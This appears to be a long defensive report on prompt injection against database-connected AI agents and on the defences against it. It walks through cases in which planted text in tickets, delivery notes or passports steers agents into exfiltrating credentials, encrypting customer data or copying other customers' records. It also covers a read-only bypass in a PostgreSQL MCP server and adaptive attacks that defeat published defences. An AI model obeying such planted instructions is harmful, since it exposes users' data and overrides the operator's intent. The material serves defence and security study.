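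Two applications had limits in their code that worked whichever model was running. Dataherald rejected every command that would change data, which prevented both the direct attack on the database and the stored attack on the email address. Na2SQL ran only one query per question, so planted text could not trigger a second one. But Na2SQL did not ban write commands, so the analysts could still change data by asking directly. Neither limit stopped planted text from changing an answer.

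Pedro and colleagues report that public accounts of attackers destroying a company's database this way are still rare. They suggest this is because companies disclose little and the technology is new. They also cite three CVE records for flaws in the frameworks, so developers have had to fix this problem in released software.

### Four defences in the program

Pedro and colleagues built LangShield, a set of defences for LangChain. The defence with the least overhead is a query check, in which ordinary software parses the model's SQL and rejects everything except SELECT commands. This adds an average of 0.7 milliseconds. The check stopped all the attacks that changed data, but an injected prompt can still make the model read any table that the database account can read.

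For reads, LangShield rewrites the query. Suppose Smith's customer number is 52, and a steered model asks for the status of every order in the shop. The program replaces the table's name with a smaller query that selects only Smith's orders:

```
SELECT status FROM orders
SELECT status FROM (SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 52) AS orders
```

The model wrote the first line, and the database receives the second. Even a query for every row returns only Smith's rows. Rewriting a query takes 1.87 milliseconds on average. It protects only the tables that the developer has listed in a configuration file, and the program has to find every mention of those tables in the query. As with escaping, the protection fails if the program and the database interpret the same text differently.

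In the third defence, the program fetches Smith's own data in advance and puts it in the prompt, so the model can often answer without querying the database. This suits small amounts of data, because a longer prompt costs more and takes longer to process. If the model keeps its query tool, an injection can still steer it into looking up other customers.

The last defence is a second model that checks the query results for injected instructions before the main model sees the results. It caught 99.55% of 1,120 attacks, missing five, and raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results. Operators should expect worse performance in practice. Many of the attacks were machine-written variations on the two analysts' attacks, and nobody had adapted them to get past this guard. GPT-4 wrote the harmless results. Real delivery notes often contain genuine instructions, such as to leave a parcel with a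 neighbour, and could set off more false alarms.

The guard is also by far the slowest of the four. Pedro and colleagues report an average of 0.43 seconds per check, but their total of 64 seconds for 60 malicious prompts works out at slightly more than one second each. Either delay is tolerable in a chat.

Some developers might prefer to have a second model check the query. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving a second model the finished SQL and the user's permissions, and asking whether the user was allowed to run it. On the harder of two datasets, GPT-4o-mini in this role caught 94.7% of the forbidden requests, compared with 76.2% when one model both wrote the query and applied the rules. However, more than a fifth of its refusals were mistakes.

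The researchers graded the models' answers with ordinary software that compared the tables and columns a query needed with the role's permissions. An operator can run the same comparison directly on the model's SQL, so there is little reason to use a model for a check that a short program can do exactly.

The 2023 version of the prompt-to-SQL study included stricter database permissions among its four defences. LangShield leaves them out because a developer has to set them in the database rather than in the framework. That makes sense for a LangChain extension, and Pedro and colleagues still advise developers to give the model the lowest privileges it needs. But a developer who installs LangShield without also restricting database permissions has no protection if the program's own checks fail.

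### A read-only rule outside the database

Anthropic's reference MCP server for PostgreSQL had such a failure. The server accepted any query from a model and was supposed to run it in read-only mode. It first opened a read-only transaction, which is a group of commands that PostgreSQL handles as a unit and in which it rejects any change to data. It then sent the model's text to the database.

Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains why the read-only mode failed. The server sent the text in a form that can hold several commands, and the read-only mode did not reliably cover all of them. It was part of the same database session as the commands it was meant to restrict, so those commands could interfere with it. A model could therefore change or delete data with the full rights of the server's account.

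The repaired server sends the model's text as a prepared statement, which can hold only one command. This keeps the command inside the read-only transaction, but it doesn't make the query itself any safer. The server also closes the connection after each call, so that one caller's changes to the session can't affect the next caller.

A restricted database account would have stopped the unauthorised writes without either change. If the account has no permission to delete a table, the database rejects the deletion whether or not the transaction is read-only. Datadog Security Labs recommend such an account in any case, but warn that it doesn't solve the whole problem. Several callers may share one connection, and a caller without write permission could still change the connection's settings. For example, a caller could set a very short time limit on queries, which would make other people's queries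 fail until the server replaced the connection.

An independent researcher reported the flaw on 27 November 2024, eight days after the server's first release. Datadog, unaware of that report, sent Anthropic its own report and a patch on 1 April 2025. Zed Industries, which maintains its own copy of the server, released a repaired version on 9 April, the day it received the patch. Anthropic fixed its source code on 29 May and archived the project, but never published the repaired package. In August, people were still downloading the vulnerable package about 21,000 times a week.

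The flaw also remained in a ready-to-run copy that had more than 100,000 downloads on Docker Hub, a site for sharing packaged software. The security company TrendAI connected that copy to a simulated support desk in a test described in *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*. The agent read customers' tickets and replied in comments the customers could see. The same database held a table of login tokens and other credentials, which the agent's account could read but customers could not.

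The agent followed an instruction injected into one ticket. It read the credentials, then used the server's flaw to write them into the ticket's comments, where the attacker could collect them. TrendAI reported the flaw to Docker on 28 January 2026, and Docker later removed the copy.

The write succeeded, so the database account must have had permission to add comments. The server's read-only rule was the only safeguard against the write. An account without write permission would have blocked this attack despite the flaw.

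It would not have made the support desk safe, though, because the agent has to be able to reply to customers, and a steered agent could send the credentials in a reply. The better fix is to remove the account's access to the credentials, which the agent doesn't need to answer support tickets.

TrendAI argue that traditional defences can't detect attacks like this, because the agent uses only tables it has permission to use. That is true of the permissions in their tests, which were much broader than the tasks required. In a second test, an agent only had to set the priority of support tickets, but its account could change the whole customer table. A hostile ticket led the agent to encrypt every customer's email address with a passphrase the attacker had chosen. If the account had been able to change only the priority column, the database would have rejected that command.

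The attack in the third test is harder to prevent with table permissions. An agent read the text of uploaded passports and saved the details in a database table. Hidden text in one passport led it to copy other customers' details into the attacker's record, which the site then displayed for the attacker to confirm. The agent needed access to that table, so the database would have had to distinguish one customer's rows from another's. TrendAI used SQLite, which has no user accounts, so an operator would have to enforce that distinction in the program or switch to another database.

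### What each control stops

A steered model can do anything that the remaining controls permit, so an operator has to know what each one leaves open.

| Control | What it stops | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Database role | Use of tables, columns or commands outside the role | Reading every row of the tables inside it |
| Read-only account | Changes to stored data | Reading whatever the account can read |
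| View | Access to columns and rows that the view omits | Reading everything in the view, whoever is asking |
| Row-level security | Access to other people's rows | Misuse of the user's own rows |
| Check on the parsed query | Commands, tables and functions that aren't on a list | Any harmful query that fits the list |
| Query rewriting | Access to other people's rows in listed tables | Access to tables missing from the list |
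| Row limit | Copying a large table with one query | Many small queries, and totals |
| Time limit | Very slow queries | Many fast ones |

A database role is a named set of permissions that an administrator gives to one or more accounts. The simplest case is a read-only account. Many databases can also set permissions for individual columns and types of command, which is precise enough for the agent that sets ticket priorities.

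A view suits the Leeds analyst. The administrator could create one that shows only the date, courier, city and delay of each delivery, and give the agent's account access to the view but not to the tables behind it. The model can then write any query, including one that nobody foresaw, and still read only that data. If the account could also read the tables, the model could bypass the view by querying them directly.

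This view also keeps the delivery notes away from the model. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* proposes a general rule that an agent could make arbitrary queries as long as unchecked text never reached its prompt. The view is a crude version of that rule. Its drawback is that the agent can't read the notes, even when an analyst wants to know why deliveries were late and the notes might contain the answer.

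Customers who use a chat agent share the same tables but should see different rows. Row-level security lets the administrator attach a condition to a table, such as that the customer number must match the current user's, and the database applies it to every query on that table. This works like LangShield's rewriting, except that the database applies the condition after parsing the query itself, so there is no separate parser that could interpret the query differently. PostgreSQL normally exempts a table's owner from these conditions, so an agent shouldn't connect as the owner.

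Row-level security also requires the database to identify the current user. Wang and colleagues note that many data agents connect through one shared account that can read far more than most of their users. With only that account to go on, the database can't apply different rules to different users. The operator can give each user a separate database account, or attach the user's identity to the session, as Oracle's MCP server does. If the identity is attached to the session, the model's SQL must not be able to change it, or the rule will have the same weakness as the PostgreSQL server's read-only mode.

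A check on the parsed query is useful for restrictions that permissions don't express well, such as a ban on certain combinations of tables. The check has to examine the whole query, whereas the Apache Pinot server examined only the first word. It also needs a list of permitted functions, because in PostgreSQL even a query that contains only a SELECT command can call a function that changes data.

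Database permissions can make an assistant less useful. In Fei and Yang's example, a sales analyst asks which departments earn the most per employee. The model writes a correct query, but the database rejects it because the analyst has no access to the employee table, and the analyst gets an error message instead of an answer. Describing the permissions in the prompt therefore still makes sense, because the model will write fewer queries that fail. The database will catch the ones that break the rules.

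### Limits on rows and time

LangChain's standard prompt includes an instruction to return no more than a set number of rows, but a steered model can ignore it. A program can enforce the limit by discarding everything after, say, the hundredth row. Some of the applications that Pedro's group tested cut off long query results, and the group found that this made stored attacks harder because the planted text might not fit.

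A row limit restricts what the model receives, but not how much work the database does. A query that compares every customer with every other customer and counts the matches returns a single row, however long it takes. Wang and colleagues tested requests of this kind on LAMBDA, an open-source data agent that had no way to cancel a running query. Eight of the 25 requests ran past the researchers' 30-minute limit. In one of them, the model wrote a query that paired every row of one table with every row of another. Each table had 13.8 million rows, which makes about 190 trillion pairs.

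This can happen without anyone breaking an access rule or intending harm. The Leeds analyst could cause it with a badly phrased question. A time limit stops the query, but the operator should make sure that the model can't change the limit. Datadog found that a caller of the PostgreSQL server could change it, because the limit was a setting of the shared session. A separate program that cancels slow queries doesn't have this weakness.

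### Totals that reveal one person's data

An operator might let an agent see only totals, so that no query returns an individual's record. But comparing two totals can still reveal one person's data. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks for the total tax paid in all regions, then for the total excluding the North. Only one taxpayer lives in the North, so the difference between the two totals is that person's tax.

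None of the controls in the table would stop this. The user may have permission to see both totals, and each query is fast and returns one row. A rule against totals that cover only a few people wouldn't help either, because both totals cover almost everybody.

The researchers tried to reconstruct protected records by combining permitted queries. They succeeded in 8% to 44% of attempts on four open-source agents, 12% on Google's BigQuery and none on Databricks. When they gave agents a general goal and let them choose the queries, one of 25 attempts on Databricks succeeded, so an agent can combine totals in this way even if the user doesn't understand the method.

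To prevent it, software has to keep track of what a user has already learned, limit the number of queries, or add a small random error to each total, a technique called differential privacy. An error of two or three would hardly matter to an analyst counting thousands of late deliveries in Leeds, but it would make the figures useless for a village with only three.

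## Whether instructions and data can be separated inside a model

Views, permissions and row limits are necessary because planted text can steer the model. If a model always treated a delivery note as information and never as an instruction, stored prompt injection would stop working. An operator would then have to guard only against malicious users and the model's own mistakes. In 2022, Willison wanted prompts to work this way. David C argues that current models can't keep instructions and data apart and may never be able to.

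### The NCSC's argument

David C's post for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) makes the argument in four steps:

1. SQL injection has a cure, the parameterised query, because a database can handle commands and values differently.
2. A language model makes no such distinction. It only predicts the next token from the text so far.
3. Training, marking and detection all try to add a concept of "instruction" and "data" to a technology that has neither. Prompt injection may therefore never be fully mitigated.
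4. Designers should treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". They should reduce the likelihood and the impact of attacks, and if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

The first step is true of parameterised queries, but only because their interface keeps commands and values separate. When a query is built as a string, a database can't reliably distinguish the two either, as the apostrophe in O'Brien showed.

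Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) point out in *StruQ* that an application currently has to send a language model its instructions and its data as a single text. They compare this to a flaw in the early telephone network, where payphones sent control signals as tones on the same line as the caller's voice. One caller found that a toy whistle from a cereal box produced the right tone, and used it to make free calls. A separate channel for the signals fixed the flaw, and they think language models need the same change.

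A separate channel for data helps only if the receiver keeps data and instructions apart. A database does this by parsing the whole query before it uses the data. But a model has to read a delivery note to answer a question about it, and the same network processes the note and the instructions together.

The second step is accurate but proves less than it seems to, because predicting the next token doesn't limit what the prediction can depend on. If software marks where each piece of text came from, training can make the model respond differently to the same sentence based on where it appears. The experiments below show that this works to a considerable degree.

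The model still learns only a tendency, and no separate mechanism enforces it. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) cites research suggesting that models may identify a speaker by the form of the text instead of its true source. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Poireault (2026) quotes Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor who sees no reliable way to enforce privileges within a single sequence of tokens.

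David C states the third step with varying certainty, writing that full mitigation "may never" come, that there is "a good chance" it won't, and at one point that the risk "can't be mitigated". Nobody has proved that last claim. There is much better support for the weaker claim that nobody can currently guarantee a model's resistance. The guarantee for a bound value covers every possible value, but a developer can only test a model on examples, and Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, calculate that there are about 10^250 possible texts of 50 tokens. They report broad agreement among researchers that prompt injection can be contained but not, in practice, solved.

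The fourth step doesn't depend on the word "never", because a designer should plan for a confused model as long as nobody can rule one out, and today nobody can. Better training might one day disprove the word "inherently", and several research groups are trying to do that.

### Marking the data

The easiest approach is to change the prompt without changing the model. In data marking, software puts markers around each tool result, and the developer instructs the model in the prompt to ignore any instructions between them. Microsoft's version is called Spotlighting. A related method repeats the user's request after the tool result, so that the user's instruction comes last.

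*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out 97 tasks with several tools. An attack succeeds if the agent makes the malicious tool call. The strongest of four ready-made attacks worked on an undefended GPT-4o agent 42.5% of the time. Markers reduced this to 30.9%, and repeating the request to 18.9%.

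The defences had little effect on the agent's performance when there was no attack. It completed 81.4% of its tasks undefended, 77.3% with markers and 82.5% with the repeated request. But both methods rely on some text in the prompt outweighing the rest. The access rules on Pedro's job site relied on the same thing, and visitors got around them with their own messages.

### Training a model to ignore one channel

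StruQ, short for structured queries, goes further by changing the model as well. Its designers took the comparison with parameterised queries literally and gave the model separate inputs for the instruction and the data:

1. Ordinary software joins the two inputs, using reserved tokens to show where the data begins. It first deletes anything in the data that matches a reserved marker.
2. The researchers train the model on ordinary instructions and answers. They leave half of the examples unchanged. In the other half, if an example includes data, they add an instruction from some other example to the data but keep the original answer. The model learns to answer the real instruction and ignore the extra one.

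The first part is a restriction in code, and an outsider can't forge the marker because the software always removes it. The second part depends on training, which can't give the same certainty. In a parameterised query, code both separates the data from the instructions and prevents the data from being run as instructions.

Chen and colleagues tested StruQ on 208 short tasks, planting a request in the data to print a particular word. Before the training, hand-written attacks worked up to 96% of the time on two small models, Llama 7B and Mistral 7B. Afterwards, none worked more than 2% of the time. Attacks that software had optimised against the model were harder to stop. The success rate of the strongest fell from 97% to 58% on Llama and from 99% to 56% on Mistral.

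The models remained about as useful after the training as before. GPT-4 rated Llama's answers better than an older model's 67.6% of the time, compared with 67.2% before the training. For Mistral, the rate fell from 80.0% to 78.7%.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, suspected that StruQ's remaining weakness came from its training goal. StruQ teaches the model the right answer but never shows it the wrong one. A model can produce so many different texts that making one more likely does little to make another less likely. SecAlign therefore trains on pairs of answers. The good answer responds to the user, and the bad one responds to the planted instruction. For each pair, training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

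```
−log σ( β × (G − B) )
```

G measures how much more likely the good answer has become since this training began. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. B is the same measure for the bad answer. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The quantity shrinks as G rises relative to B, so the training makes the good answer more likely relative to the bad one. Software can assemble the pairs from existing examples, so nobody has to label the answers by hand.

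On newer versions of the two small models, the strongest optimised attacks worked 89% and 97% of the time without a defence. StruQ reduced these rates to 27% and 45%, and SecAlign reduced them to 1% and 8%. SecAlign did not lower the models' usefulness scores, and the SecAlign paper describes the result as a hint that secure models might be possible.

Those scores came from general questions, not agent tasks. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, applied the same training to the much larger Llama 3.3 70B and found that the share of AgentDojo tasks it completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. No attack succeeded, but that is weak evidence of security when the agent could do so little.

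The cause was that SecAlign had always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In an agent's prompt, the last instruction is often the user's request. Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the planted instructions at the beginning of the data and uses example answers generated by the model itself. With these changes, the agent completed 84.5% of its tasks, and attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 14.7% with no defence.

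The gain in usefulness seems limited to that Llama model. On Qwen3.6-27B, a newer open model, the task completion rate fell from 89.7% to 87.6%, while the attack success rate fell from 26.7% to 2.2%.

The research programme's best evidence comes from another of their tests, in which the researchers asked the model to rephrase sentences that were themselves instructions, without carrying them out. The original Llama did this correctly 19.8% of the time and the trained one 78.9%. The training had made the model better at handling an instruction as text, not just more reluctant to act on it.

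### Ranking instructions by their source

StruQ has two levels, instruction and data, while an instruction hierarchy has more and ranks them. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the original 2024 hierarchy had three levels, and its designers trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between them. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes the order OpenAI uses now, with the system message first, followed by the developer's message, the user's message and tool results.

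They also define the rule exactly. Number the sources from the highest rank to the lowest. Let C be the set of replies that a source's instructions allow, and let B be the set of replies still allowed after the model has considered that source:

```
B(i) = B(i−1) ∩ C(i)    if at least one reply remains
B(i) = B(i−1)           otherwise
```

Each source can narrow the model's options, but the model ignores an instruction that would leave it with none. For example, if the shop's own message allows the assistant to discuss only the customer's orders, the model should ignore an instruction in a delivery note to list everybody's orders, because the two conflict.

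A note asking the assistant to end its reply by praising a rival shop may not conflict with any higher-priority instruction. Under the formula, the model should then obey the note, whereas under StruQ's rule it should ignore every instruction in it. The shop can prevent this by forbidding the model to follow instructions in tool results, but a hierarchy that ranks instructions doesn't automatically separate them from data.

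Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple conflicts that a short program could grade, such as keeping a PIN secret. A second model wrote each hostile message, tested it on the model in training and revised it based on the result. The training set also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, because a model could otherwise score well by refusing everything.

The model's average score across 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. It resisted 100% of the prompt injections in OpenAI's internal set, up from 44%. Its science and mathematics scores held steady, but it did slightly worse in ordinary chats, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66% and a measure of users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

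*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites three other evaluations that found the hierarchy brittle in commercial models, which can give a user's request more weight than the privileged instruction it contradicts.

### Filters that clean the text first

An operator who rents a commercial model can't retrain it, but can filter text before the model reads it. Some filters only detect injections and reject the whole text. DataFilter, which Wang and colleagues built from a small Llama model, removes the injected instruction and passes on the rest.

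Harmless text also contains instructions, which is a problem for DataFilter as it is for LangShield's guard. An early version of DataFilter processed the data without the user's request. It stopped every AgentDojo attack by deleting anything that resembled an instruction, including harmless items on to-do lists. The final version also processes the request, so it can identify which sentences belong to the task.

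DataFilter reduced the success rate of the attack that had worked 42.5% of the time on GPT-4o to zero, and the highest rate among the four attacks was 1.2%. The share of tasks completed fell from 81.4% to 79.4%. The researchers estimate that the filter adds about half a second and a twentieth of a US cent to each task.

Rejecting whole texts can reduce task completion much more. With DataSentinel, a detector trained to be highly sensitive, the same agent completed only 36.6% of its tasks because the detector kept raising false alarms.

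### When attackers adapt

Most of these figures come from attacks that predate the defence or were not designed to beat it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, designed attacks to beat 12 published defences. Their software proposed an attack, tried it on the defended model, used the result to improve it and repeated the process. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants.

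Most of the defences had originally reported success rates near zero. The adapted attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time:

- Data marking and repeating the request had each held ready-made AgentDojo attacks to as little as 1%. Adapted attacks got past both more than 95% of the time.
- Meta-SecAlign went from 2% to 96%.
- StruQ failed in every case the researchers tested.
- Three of the four detectors failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

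On a selection of the same problems, the software found a working attack for 69%, and the human participants together found one for every problem.

These rates are for a determined attacker with a lot of computing power and sometimes information that an outsider wouldn't have, such as a detector's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. A rate of 96% therefore means that someone who can practise against the defence will probably find a delivery note that works, not that a stranger's first note would work 96 times out of 100.

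Wang and colleagues included the same type of adapted attack in their own study, which allows a comparison on one benchmark:

| Defence on AgentDojo | Ready-made attack | Adapted attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 100% | 81.4% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 35.7% | 94% | 71.1% |
| Data marking | 30.9% | 99% | 77.3% |
| Repeated request | 18.9% | 95% | 82.5% |
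| PromptArmor (filter) | 0.4% | 93% | 72.2% |
| DataFilter | 0.0% | 83% | 79.4% |

An operator who looked only at the second column would expect much larger differences between these defences than the third column shows. DataFilter is still the best of the group in the third column, but its advantage over no defence shrinks to 17 percentage points.

Damianakis and Psounis offer one reason the standard tests were so reassuring. They sorted thousands of attacks from public collections by how they work on the model. Widely used agent benchmarks cover only some of these types, and in one competition the attackers favored types that those benchmarks underrepresent.

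Something similar happened earlier with image classifiers. Researchers kept publishing defences against images altered to fool a classifier, and others kept breaking them. According to Nasr and colleagues, the only training that gave meaningful protection used software to search for the most damaging attack on the model during training. Even then, the model was protected only against the kinds of attack used in the search.

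Guo and colleagues' training for the instruction hierarchy follows this idea, since its hostile messages adapt to the model as it improves. They then offered 127 people a bounty, usually $510 for each combination of model and task type, to break the models. The attackers succeeded in 36.2% of their assignments before the training and 11.7% afterwards, although they made more attempts afterwards. The success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. When a second copy of the model checked each answer, the attackers succeeded in 7.1% of assignments and 0.2% of attempts.

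This is real progress against determined attackers, and it counts against the most pessimistic reading of the NCSC's argument. But the assignments came from the same families of simple tasks as the training, such as protecting a PIN, and agents do more complicated work. Guo and colleagues also trained a model to attack the improved one, and the attacking model's success rate kept rising as its training continued.

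The Meta-SecAlign study provides similar evidence. An optimised attack that worked 98.1% of the time on the undefended Llama model still worked 47.1% of the time after the training. Chen and colleagues conclude that prompt injection "is not solved".

### Results for commercial models

Developers of commercial models publish some of their own results in system cards, the test reports released with a new model. These results depend heavily on the agent's task and how many attempts the attacker gets.

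VentureBeat reports that none of 200 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

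The one-attempt figure estimates the risk from a hostile text that the agent reads once. The 200-attempt figure is the share of cases in which at least one attempt worked, and it is the better guide if the attacker can keep trying, for example by placing several orders with the shop, each with a different delivery note. The attempts clearly weren't independent, and some cases must have been much easier to break than others. If every attempt had a 17.8% chance of working, the attacker would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts rather than 200.

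Claude Fable 5, released in June, resisted adapted attacks in coding better than Claude Opus 4.8 did. Digital Applied (2026) gives attack success rates of 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The lower figure is more reassuring if it is a share of scenarios, because almost all of them then withstood 200 attempts. If it is a share of attempts, attacks succeeded nearly once per scenario on average.

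Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, the version of the same model with fewer restrictions, had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company. On Anthropic's own safety tests for coding and computer use, it scored better than one earlier model and worse than another.

OpenAI's results also depended on the setting. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack came through the chat, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. Those are the routes that matter for a database agent.

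The Meta-SecAlign study provides an outside measurement of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. On AgentDojo, ready-made attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro 2.3% of the time and against GPT-5 0.2% of the time. Both models did much worse on SEP, a benchmark that plants an ordinary request in the data and checks whether its answer appears in the reply. Gemini 3 Pro followed the planted request 74.6% of the time, GPT-5 52.6%, and the specially trained Llama 4.0%.

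These commercial models may have learned to recognise suspicious actions rather than to separate instructions from data. That protects an agent from a planted request to send somebody's files to a stranger, but it would help less when the request looks like part of the job, such as looking up one more customer. The comparison is rough, because the commercial models had other defences and the Llama model was trained for this kind of test.

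All the Claude and GPT figures here are for models that now have successors. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* both date from September 2026.

### What a 99% defence is worth

Willison's objection to defences that work only 99% of the time applies to all of these methods. Willison argues that if defences against SQL injection were no better, nothing people do online that involves a relational database would be safe.

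Nasr and colleagues broke all the detectors they tested but still recommend using them. Detectors are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Many real attacks are like this. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks they had found on GitHub, four of the five models carried out none of them.

A lower success rate also forces the attacker to make more attempts. In two public competitions that Damianakis and Psounis examined, only about 2% of the distinct attacks succeeded. David C advises operators to log failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine the attack and may reveal it in the process. However, an attacker can often practise elsewhere, since anyone can rent the commercial model that the shop uses, and those failures will not appear in the shop's logs.

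Willison is right that a 99% defence can't replace a parameterised query, but it is still worth using alongside other defences. The harm from the remaining 1% of attacks depends on what the agent can access. If the shop's assistant can look up only the logged-in customer's orders and can't send them elsewhere, a successful injection might make it tell Smith that a parcel is lost. If it can read the whole customer table and send email, one successful injection could expose every customer in the table, and none of the published results is good enough to justify that access.

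## How restrictions in code and defences in the model work together

Defences in the model lower the chance that hostile text will steer an agent, and restrictions in code limit what the agent can do if that happens.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats text-based defences as a way to reduce risk, secondary to a boundary that ordinary software enforces. A failure rate of a few percent may be acceptable for the quality of an answer, but it is too high for an irreversible action because an attacker can retry. Even a perfect detector could only establish that a prompt contains untrusted text, and the shop would still have to decide whether the requested operation is authorised.

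### One hundred hostile gifts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

In a hypothetical example, a shop has 50,000 customers, and an attacker sends gifts to 100 of them, each with a hostile delivery note. Each recipient asks the shop's assistant about the parcel once. The assistant has an email tool, so a note that works can make it send the attacker whatever it can read. One success exposes all 50,000 customers if the assistant has full database rights, but only one customer if it has just the session tool described earlier, which returns the logged-in customer's own orders.

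| Chance that each note works | Chance that at least one of 100 works | Expected customers exposed, full database rights | Expected customers exposed, session tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.997% | 49,999 | 10 |
| 1% | 63% | 31,700 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 4,760 | 0.1 |

Better training moves the shop down one row in the table, and a narrower tool moves it one column to the right. At 1% per note, the narrower tool reduces the expected harm by a factor of about 32,000.

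The table also shows that a better model reduces expected harm by a larger percentage when the code limits the damage. If the attack success rate falls from 10% to 1% per note, expected harm falls by only 37% when the agent has full rights, because the attacker needs just one success in a hundred notes. With the session tool, it falls by 90%.

### Where the formula goes wrong

Real attack attempts are rarely independent. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred.

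One likely reason is that some tasks are much easier to hijack than others. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark by how much the user's request left open. Against an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, a ready-made attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, such as a to-do list, and at most 63.9% of the time when the request named the action.

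An average success rate doesn't show how much conversations differ. Suppose injected notes never work in half of the shop's conversations and work 2% of the time in the other half. The average is still 1%, but a hundred attempts on a randomly chosen conversation have a 43% chance of at least one success, compared with 63% if the rate were 1% in every conversation. Sending the same note a hundred times is also closer to one attempt than to a hundred, because a wording that has failed on a model will often fail again.

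An attacker who learns from failures does better than the formula predicts. Ma and colleagues gave their software six rounds to rewrite an injected instruction, telling it only how often each version had worked. A detector called PIGuard had blocked every ready-made attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. A shop that put the ready-made attacks' 0% success rate into the formula would have calculated that it faced no risk, however many notes arrived.

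*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) includes an attacker of this kind, whose strength grows with each attempt. It also includes a fully compromised model, which obeys every injected instruction and keeps asking a human for approval. Designers can make the same assumption by setting p to 1 and working out what the agent could still do. In the gift example, the agent could expose 50,000 customers if it had full rights, but only 100 if it had the session tool.

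A correct restriction in code blocks the forbidden action every time, but if it has a flaw, anyone who finds the flaw can exploit it repeatedly, as with the read-only mode of Anthropic's PostgreSQL server. Operators therefore have good reason to use more than one restriction. For an application like TicketOracle, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian propose that the program build each web address from a checked event identifier, so that the model never supplies an address. They also propose that the network block requests to internal addresses, which would still protect the administrative interface if the program's own check failed.

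### Rights that drop with what the agent reads

David C relays a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A shop's agent that reads email from strangers would then have only tools that the shop would give a stranger.

The rule is close to one in Biba's 1977 model of data integrity, which Narisetty and colleagues apply to agents. In that model, a program that reads less trustworthy data drops to that data's level of trust and can no longer change anything more trustworthy.

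This would close a gap that the session tool leaves open. After reading a note from whoever sent Smith a gift, the assistant would have only the sender's rights, so it could no longer look up Smith's other orders. But Smith might well ask about another order next, and the assistant would have to refuse. The shop's software could avoid this refusal by removing the note and any text the model wrote after reading it before Smith's next question is added to the prompt, and then restoring the assistant's rights.

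To apply the rule, the software needs a label showing who wrote each piece of text. One row of the orders table may contain a status from the shop and a note from a customer, so a single label for the whole row would be wrong for one of them. Users also paste in text they didn't write. Narisetty and colleagues consider this labelling under-specified in every system they surveyed. One deployed system treats unlabelled text as trusted.

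The rule is hardest to apply when text from a stranger is supposed to lead to an action. A user might ask an agent to read an email and add any meeting it proposes to the calendar. The sender has no right to edit that calendar, so a strict version of the rule forbids the task. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem in this area. Some systems ask the user to approve the action, but *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* warns that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions.

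### An SQL agent that never sees its results

*Design Patterns* describes several designs for an agent much like the Leeds analyst's. The agent answers questions such as which of two products has the better sales outlook. It writes SQL to fetch the data and Python code to analyse it and draw charts, and repeats both steps until it judges the answer good enough. A hostile user, or an attacker who plants text in the database, could try to make the agent leak or destroy data, run harmful Python code, or use up the server's capacity.

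In the simplest design, the agent can query everything and run any code, and detectors at various points try to catch attacks. This makes the agent very useful but easy to attack.

The safer design is the one mentioned earlier, in which the model writes the code but never reads the results. The user can still get an answer and a chart when one query is enough, but the agent can't detect when a query has failed to find the right data. Suppose the Leeds analyst asks about a courier called Northway, and the database lists it as "Northway Ltd". The query finds nothing, and the agent doesn't know to try the other name. The analyst has to notice the empty chart and ask again.

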